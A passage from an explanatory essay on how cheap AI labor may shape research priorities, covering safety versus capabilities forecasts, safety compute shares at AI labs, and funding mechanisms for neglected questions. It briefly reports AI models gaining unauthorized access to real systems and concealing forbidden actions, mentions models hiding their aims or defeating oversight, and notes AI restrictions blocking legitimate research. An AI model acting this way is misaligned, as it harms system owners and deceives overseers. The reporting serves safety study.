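| Interpretability | Safety | 5.53 |
| Better methods for initial training | Capabilities | 5.37 |
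| Scalable oversight | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The two factors with the most weight favor different fields. Capabilities research gets clearer feedback, with an average rating of 7.5 compared with 3.4 for safety. Safety research depends more on labor and less on computing power, so cheap labor should help it more, and it averages 8.1 on that factor compared with 4.5 for capabilities. These differences nearly cancel out, so factors with less weight produce most of capabilities research's overall lead of 6.45 to 5.21. These include how much a field depends on new insights, how keen companies are to automate it, and whether a misaligned AI system would have reason to sabotage it.

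The forecast gives an order but no dates, and it is sensitive to the weights. Doubling the weight of the factor that favors safety would shrink the gap from 1.24 points to about 0.14. The ratings are also opinions. Wehner averaged them with ratings from three chatbots after about a week of work and describes the uncertainty as high.

The study by Chen and colleagues supports the reasoning on both sides. The agents needed little computing power, and they worked fast because other people had already supplied clear feedback. But Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when models work on their own for days, so testing each fix could take much longer. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

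### Plans that rely on companies' AI labor

Some frontier labs hope to have AI systems do much of the safety research so that it keeps up with work on making models more powerful. There are too few human safety researchers to match thousands of agents doing that work, so agents would have to work on safety as well. But safety research would then compete with the next model for computing power. If a company gave the safety agents too little, the plan could fail even if they were honest and capable.

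OpenAI made the best-known commitment to automated safety research in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to build an automated alignment researcher at roughly human level. It pledged the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down requests for processors.

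A company that promises its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it has secured so far, spread evenly over four years, could keep that promise and still end up devoting a tiny share to safety. If it had secured 100 units when it made the pledge, it would have to give the team 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company's use grew to 1,000 units in the final year, the team's 5 would be half of 1 percent.

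The public learned about the shortfall because people resigned and talked about it, but a company that takes processors away from automated researchers may face no resignations.

Outsiders now have one figure to watch. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the share doesn't measure the whole effort. Half-hour training runs on one processor fit that explanation. But AI labor is becoming a much larger resource to allocate, with Claude leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than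 1 percent in February.

### A shorter horizon for interpretability

A company can also change which safety questions it funds. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while keeping some basic science.

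His reasons are about safety, not sales. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes will miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

Those are good reasons to work on urgent problems, but they make questions that would take five years to answer a lower priority for the team, however valuable the answers. Bell Labs cut back its long-term work after AT&T lost its monopoly. At Anthropic the pressure comes from the models' behavior, but it could reduce long-term work in a similar way.

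This matters more because Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from longer-horizon work a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) describes how the team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models toward problems on which it can measure progress.

Work on fully understanding neural networks continues elsewhere. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata, who wrote the paper, works at Goodfire, a company outside the frontier labs, and wants to use agents to run experiments on networks at a much larger scale. He presents his view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the two labs reduced their work on full understanding just as that goal was becoming more feasible.

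### Companies need safe products

AI companies have commercial reasons to fund safety research, since customers don't want agents that lie to them or break into other people's computers. Incidents can also prompt companies to act quickly. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident five days later. By the end of August, Anthropic had made changes and described them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It attributed the incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

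This incentive is strongest for faults that people notice and can trace to one company. Most of the ten faults in Chen and colleagues' study are like that. A chatbot that invents facts or leaks private information will lose customers.

If a model behaved well for customers but concealed its aims, its maker would lose no sales until the model acted on them, so the commercial incentive to address this problem is weak. The incentive is also weak for multi-agent safety, as Delaney and colleagues predicted. Fixing a fault after an incident works only if people can recover from the first serious incident.

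### What outsiders can run for themselves

Without waiting for this incentive to work, anyone outside the companies can pay to use a public model to study a safety question of their choice, and the costs in Chen and colleagues' study suggest that many could afford to. Repeating the search for all ten faults would cost about $17,000, or $1,700 per fault. Anthropic and OpenAI typically offer outside safety researchers $1,000 of free model use, which would buy 250 agent-hours at $4 per hour, slightly more than one full search needs.

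Research on larger models costs more. Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on an open model with 72 billion parameters. At the same hourly rate, the agents would have cost about $8,000, plus the cost of the processors used to train and test the model. A university laboratory with a grant could pay for that.

Slow tests are a bigger obstacle. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 processor-hours, or $225 at $3 an hour. If each attempt needed two days on one processor to show whether a fix had worked, 150 attempts would cost $21,600. If each needed a hundred processors for that long, the total would be over $2 million. Outsiders can therefore afford searches like the ones in the study, but would struggle to pay for work on the long-running failures that Chen and colleagues expect to be hardest to fix.

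Outside researchers also depend on companies for access to models. They can change an open model's training and inspect its internal workings. Companies sometimes make this research easier by sharing tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. They released the code and a demonstration on an open model, so outsiders can use the tool to study questions that Anthropic didn't assign.

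A paying customer can send questions to Claude but can't inspect its internal activity in the same way. An outsider also couldn't have repeated the experiment on the unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's cooperation. Results from open models may not carry over to closed ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders don't know whether its techniques apply to the frontier labs' models, whose designs are secret. The author thinks at least some of the techniques probably do.

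Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organizations work inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They will have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of computing power that goes to safety. To pursue a new question about Claude's inner workings, an evaluator would also need processors and the freedom to do so.

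## Proposals for keeping unpaid questions open

An outside evaluator at an AI company can pursue her own question only if someone gives her processors, data and permission. Several proposals would supply these to people whose questions no company wants to fund. Each would also give someone the power to choose among questions, so it matters who holds that power.

### Who ought to choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known answer in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He rejects both "vulgar democracy," in which research follows whatever preferences citizens happen to have, and elitism, in which scientists or their funders decide. According to *American Scientist*, he sees the present system as elitism, run by scientists and "paymasters."

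Kitcher calls his alternative well-ordered science. Dale Jamieson sets out the steps in *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002), his review of Kitcher's book in Issues in Science and Technology. People with different preferences learn what research could offer, take one another's wishes into account and revise their own. They list the problems they want to tackle and say how much each one matters. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, a disinterested arbitrator draws up several possible agendas, and the group votes on them. Science is well ordered if its priorities match the ones this process would have produced, even if nobody holds these meetings. *Science and the Common Good* (Longino, 2002) notes that the public would control the agenda and the uses of research but not its methods.

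In *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, Reiss and Kitcher (2009) apply the ideal to medicine. They argue that diseases that are about equally tractable should receive research money roughly in proportion to the suffering they cause. Yet in figures they cite from 2004, malaria, pneumonia, diarrhea and tuberculosis accounted for 21 percent of the world's disease burden and received 0.31 percent of health research spending.

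Jamieson doubts that the procedure would produce the results Kitcher hopes for. Informed voters might give up particle physics for a war on aging, or accept a policy that helps almost everyone but leaves the poorest slightly worse off. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that neither Kitcher's arguments nor the usual arguments for democracy justify the ideal. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* finds the ideal a poor guide to research that companies organize for profit. Because the deliberation is imaginary, a government and its critics can each claim that it would have supported them. It is hard to imagine informed people from every country settling on 0.31 percent, so the ideal can help spot extreme neglect, but it is less useful for ranking priorities.

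### If an AI could predict what people want

A good enough AI system might work out what Kitcher's voters would decide. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, accept this but still want people to choose. They compare the choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, its prediction could not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They also think that people form their values partly by deliberating, so an AI could not discover all of those values beforehand.

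Heidari and Mohseni's scheme divides authority between two groups. Public institutions and affected communities decide research goals, priorities and uses, while researchers decide on hypotheses, methods and interpretations. AI may suggest agendas or summarize what the public prefers, but a named person must answer for each question, give reasons for pursuing it and have real power to reject the AI's suggestion. Heidari and Mohseni ask for this because no one can observe whether a person chose a question or accepted the one an AI ranked first.

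In their own paper, Heidari discloses that Anthropic's Claude suggested the wording of the test they use to decide which tasks AI may do, and that it identified four of the main objections they answer. She adopted the wording with minor changes and takes responsibility for it, which satisfies their rule.

Citizens don't vote on research questions now, which weakens the comparison with elections. Heidari and Mohseni concede this but argue that it is a reason to include more people. They would keep full deliberation for major priorities and let AI handle many routine choices by standards that people set. With AI agents, though, a routine choice can set a major priority. In Fujimura's experiments, a sentence or two about the area seemed to shift almost every question the agent proposed. If a company gives the same description to thousands of agents, someone should be publicly accountable for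 it.

### Delay, capture and bias

If AI could find a cure two years sooner without anyone stopping to understand the research, insisting on human judgment might lead to more deaths. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that works in trials before anyone can explain it, as they did with general anesthesia for more than a century. In an emergency, Heidari and Mohseni would even let AI carry out and interpret the research without human understanding, though people would still choose the question. They would allow this only if the stakes are exceptional, a democratic process approves, the researchers disclose it, and explaining the results gets priority afterward.

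This answers much of the objection, but a democratic process also takes time, so a government would need to agree on the rules before an emergency. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining results that already work still can't pay for new ones.

People who choose questions may also be biased or serve a narrow interest. Heidari and Mohseni propose that they state their reasons and override AI suggestions only openly. That might have helped when the American dental institute left a test for harmful foods out of its research priorities. A stated reason can be a pretext, but critics can at least challenge it. Replacing the people who choose with an AI system would not remove the problem, because the system's developer may have interests too. Keeping people in charge of the choice provides a check that doesn't depend on the system making the suggestions.

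None of these proposals binds companies. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that their recommendations are not enough on their own, because AI developers don't have to follow the scientific community's norms.

### What scientists want to keep in their own hands

In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), Ai2, a research institute that develops open AI models, reports interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists. Many wanted agents to take over time-consuming work such as processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. They also wanted to check how an agent reached its results, protect private data, recognize bias and know who was responsible. Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how to evaluate them.

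The scientists disagreed about which research tasks to give AI. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist would not take research ideas from AI, while an anthropologist was open to having it write the routine parts of a paper. A political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems can discuss might obstruct research on political violence or human rights abuses. A developer could thus block a research question with a safety rule meant for something else.

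Seventeen people from Ai2's existing network can't represent scientists in general, and Ai2 calls the study exploratory. Usage records suggest that many scientists are less protective of their questions than the biologist. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzes more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on OpenAI's plan for academics. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked AI to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it. People who enroll in such a plan probably like AI more than most, and all three researchers work for OpenAI. Even so, a rule that scientists must think of every question themselves would already be hard to enforce, but they could still take responsibility for the questions they pursue.

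### Public computing power and shared laboratories

The practical proposals address different causes of neglect. The counts of safety research suggested that a question may be neglected because it has no product value, its answer would be unwelcome, there is no measure of success, or researchers can't get the data.

Governments can support research that lacks product value by giving researchers free time on public processors. The United States has a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, and Europe and Canada have similar programs. Tomašev and colleagues want governments to build clusters only for foundational research. Because AI agents could request time at any moment, software would apply quotas and refer large or hard-to-evaluate requests to people.

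Public funding alone doesn't reserve computing power for unpaid questions. Canada's programs, for example, also aim to keep the profits from AI discoveries in the country. Tomašev and colleagues warn that public clusters may do little more than cut private companies' costs unless the public gets a share of the resulting income.

A modest budget of $10 million would pay for nearly 6,000 searches like those by Chen and colleagues' automated researchers, at $1,700 each. Processors accounted for less than half of that cost and Claude for the rest, so people using a public cluster would also need an open model or credit for a commercial one. They would need thousands of problems with good benchmarks too, but Chen and colleagues had assembled only ten. There is little evidence yet on whether public computing power changes what people study. Usage records show who received processor time, but not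 what they would have studied without it.

Shared laboratories could do the same for questions that need experiments. An automated laboratory has to allocate several resources together, since time on an instrument is useless to a scientist who can't get the chemical she wants to measure. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctions in which agents bid for a whole package of resources. But the highest bidder will often be a company with a product in mind, so a laboratory that wants to serve a sleeping sickness charity would have to keep some packages out of the auction.

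### Prizes and promises to buy

A prize pays whoever solves a stated problem. An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product, or to subsidize its price, if someone develops it. Both can make it profitable for a company to work on a question it would otherwise lose money on.

Reiss and Kitcher offer a rough way to estimate how large the payment must be. If *N* patients with a disease can each pay *x*, companies will neglect it when *Nx* is less than the cost of developing a drug, then commonly put at $800 million. Ten million patients who can pay $10 each would bring in $100 million, so a sponsor would have to add $700 million. If AI cut the development cost to $300 million, the sponsor would have to add only $200 million.

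The main test of such a commitment involved vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Companies had to promise ten years of supply to poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose, and in return they received another $3.50 on early doses. Each company's share of the fund was proportional to the supply it promised, so a company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent of the target of 200 million, could earn up to $225 million.

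By 2020, three companies had developed suitable vaccines and more than 150 million children had received one. In a review that year, Michael Kremer, who had helped design the idea, and two other economists estimated that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. The commitment's contribution to these results is disputed. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and two of the three new ones were near completion when the fund opened. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières argued that donors were overpaying large companies that could also sell to rich countries. But pneumococcal vaccines spread through poor countries faster than rotavirus vaccines, which had no such commitment. This suggests the commitment helped, though the two vaccines differ in other ways. The pledge probably did more to expand production than to start new research, so it is weak evidence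 that a promise of payment can get researchers to take up a neglected question.

Tomašev and colleagues would adapt these commitments for AI scientists. If an agent found a treatment for a neglected tropical disease and others validated it, software would automatically release a charity's money. They also suggest vouchers for priority time on public processors, which the winner could use or sell. These are modeled on an American program that gives the developer of a drug for a neglected disease a faster review of another drug. Novartis won that program's first voucher in 2009 for a malaria drug it had already sold abroad for years, so a voucher's sponsor has to make sure it rewards new work.

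A prize can also get a question studied when a company would rather not know the answer, because anyone may win it. In the earlier farming example, beekeepers could offer a prize for a reliable test of whether the seed coating kills bees. But the sponsor must be able to recognize a winning answer. That is possible for a vaccine, which can be checked against a specification, but nobody can specify in advance what would count as a good explanation of how soil bacteria signal.

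### Paying after the value is clear

In retroactive funding, a funder promises to reward research that turns out to be valuable, so no one has to describe the answer beforehand. The theory is that people agree more easily about what was useful than about what will be. Tomašev and colleagues propose that researchers or AI agents issue certificates that entitle the holder to a share of any future reward. Investors could buy the certificates immediately, which would pay for the research.

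Suppose the soil bacteria study costs $4,000 and has a one-in-four chance of earning a $40,000 reward in ten years, so the expected reward is $10,000. An investor who wants a return of 7 percent a year would pay about $5,100 for the certificate now, which covers the cost. If the reward came after 20 years, she would pay only about $2,600, which does not. Retroactive funding can therefore help with answers whose value takes time to appear, but not if the wait is too long.

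Retroactive funding requires someone to judge how valuable a result was. Tomašev and colleagues admit that no objective measure exists and that citation counts are deeply flawed. They hope that logs of which earlier results each agent used will make influence easier to trace, although an influential result can have little social value. Agents might also flood the market with ideas in the hope of later rewards. Tomašev and colleagues see retroactive funding as a supplement to ordinary grants because laboratories have to pay for experiments immediately.

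Tomašev and colleagues propose funding basic science by automatically taking a tiny percentage of the licensing fee whenever someone trades a commercially useful discovery. At a tenth of a percent, $10 billion in fees would yield $10 million. The income would grow with commercial research and wouldn't depend on an annual government budget, but whoever ran the fund would still have to choose the questions. Tomašev and colleagues report no trials of this or their other proposals for AI scientists.

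### Calls that name the questions

A philanthropist can instead publish the questions she wants answered and invite proposals. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) does this for AI safety. Its priorities include at least three subjects that companies or academics had reasons to avoid. One is when it makes sense to describe an AI system as having a goal. Another is whether researchers can build controlled settings that reliably produce misaligned behavior, so that they can study it. A third is when agents learn to cooperate in ways that defeat human oversight, and how failures spread among interacting systems.

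A call for proposals that lists research questions works even when nobody can sell the answers, and it can pay people who have no reason to fear the results. The sponsor still has to know that a question exists in order to list it. Schmidt Sciences allows for questions it missed by accepting proposals outside its list if they clearly serve the same scientific aims.

Myers's study of the National Institutes of Health provides the best evidence on how well targeted funding calls work. The calls drew productive scientists into new subjects, but at a high price, which AI agents may lower. Agents won't stop donors from withdrawing, though, and AI safety research has already lost one large funder suddenly.

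Heidari and Mohseni propose that funders pay for another kind of neglected work, explaining results that AI has already found. A proof that passes a computer check may be correct without any person understanding why. They would start with results that many others depend on, or whose failure would do serious harm. They also advise funders to ask applicants how they will keep control of AI-assisted research, and to support a wide range of questions because AI use seems to narrow the range that researchers study.

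### Lotteries and independent institutes

Review panels tend to agree on which proposals are bad, but they struggle to rank the good ones and may mark down unusual ideas. In a funding lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some exploratory grants this way since 2013, and the British Academy began using the method for small grants in 2022. These programs show that a lottery is workable, but they provide little evidence on whether it funds more neglected questions than a panel would.

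A lottery helps most when nobody can measure a proposal's promise, but cheap AI labor lets one applicant submit many proposals. Suppose 60 acceptable proposals compete for 12 grants. If one laboratory has its agents write another 60, it can expect to win half the grants. To prevent this, the funder would have to limit entries per person. A lottery also can't produce unusual questions if every applicant has asked the same few models for ideas.

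Independent institutes would let people look for questions over several years without needing approval for each one. The think tank IFP proposes that the American government fund 25 of them, called X-Labs, at $10 million to $50 million each per year for seven years. Some would do open-ended basic science, others would build missing data sets or tools, and a third kind would pass money on to early ideas that don't yet have wide support. Grants of $1 million to $3 million would help new teams prepare.

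At most 70 percent of the institutes could renew, so at least 8 of the 25 places would open up after seven years. That would make room for newcomers, but it could also close a good institute whose question takes 15 years to answer. IFP estimates that the first group of institutes would cost about 1 percent of the combined science budgets of three agencies. It cites the philanthropically funded Arc Institute, which developed the genetics model Evo 2, as evidence that institutes can do work that doesn't suit ordinary grants. But one success isn't enough to predict how 25 public institutes would perform, and the results of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's flexible funding may depend heavily on whom it chose to fund.

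### Access to company data

Funding doesn't help researchers who need conversations or models that only a company has, but a law could require the company to give them access. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a regulator request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The right to request unpublished data took effect only in October 2025, so it has had little time to influence research. A similar rule for AI companies would help researchers get missing data and study questions whose answers a company might not welcome, because the company could no longer prevent a study by refusing to share.

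The main objection to giving outside researchers access to company data is users' privacy. Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to study sensitive records without copying them. An outside researcher sends a request, an agent at the institution that holds the data runs the analysis in a secure system, and only checked results leave. This suits an institution that wants to cooperate, such as a hospital. When a company would rather not have a question answered, an independent body should run the agent and check the results.

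Tomašev and colleagues would accept only specific requests that match approved uses, and researchers would have to say in advance what they want to find out. Nobody could browse the records and notice an unsuspected problem. Whoever writes the list of approved uses would have some control over which questions researchers could ask.

### Obligations to pay for safety work

Governments could also require AI companies to fund safety research. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of OpenAI's spending on research computing alone would have been about $1.7 billion that year. Anthropic estimated its share at about 6 percent for one week in July 2026, so a third would be a very large increase.

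Voluntary pledges show why a rule would need clear measurement. OpenAI reportedly never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised. Even an honest company could meet a spending target with work it wanted to do anyway, such as training chatbots on human feedback.

Paying for a category of research can encourage studies of little value, as an example from medicine shows. American law extends a drug's patent by six months if the company tests the drug in children. Reiss and Kitcher observe that companies regularly run such tests on drugs for high blood pressure and high cholesterol, although the medical value for children is doubtful. The law rewards companies for testing in children whether or not children need the tests.

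A levy would avoid part of this problem. If companies paid 1 percent of their research computing budgets into an independent fund, OpenAI's contribution for 2024 would have been $50 million. The fund could pay for multi-agent safety or other subjects that companies neglect. It would still need a definition of safety work, but the companies would no longer apply it to themselves. They might try to influence the fund's choices, as the sugar industry did with the dental institute.

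### Why the measures need one another

Each measure removes some obstacles and depends on someone else to remove the others.

| Measure | Cause of neglect it addresses | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing power and laboratories | No product value | People with questions |
| Prizes and promises to buy | No product value, unwelcome answer | An answer the sponsor can check |
| Retroactive funding | No product value | Early investors and a later judge |
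| Calls that name questions | No product value, unwelcome answer | A donor who knows the question exists |
| Lotteries | No measure of success | Unusual proposals to draw from |
| Independent institutes | No product value, no measure of success | Good judgment about whom to fund |
| Required access to data | No access to data, unwelcome answer | Money and independent researchers |
| Required safety spending | No product value | A definition of what counts |

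A law could open conversation records to researchers studying whether chatbots make their users dependent, but someone would still have to pay a team with no stake in the answer. The team might need to follow users for a year and develop several good tests of dependence. A sponsor could then offer a prize for a chatbot that scored well on those tests, and outsiders could use public processors to search for a remedy. A company would still have to adopt the remedy, even though people might then use its product less.

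Research on whether AI systems can suffer is harder to support. Better access to models would give researchers more to examine, but they have no accepted test for suffering, so no sponsor can write the rules for a prize. For now, the research depends on institutes, donors and universities that will pay people to think about the question for years without measurable results.
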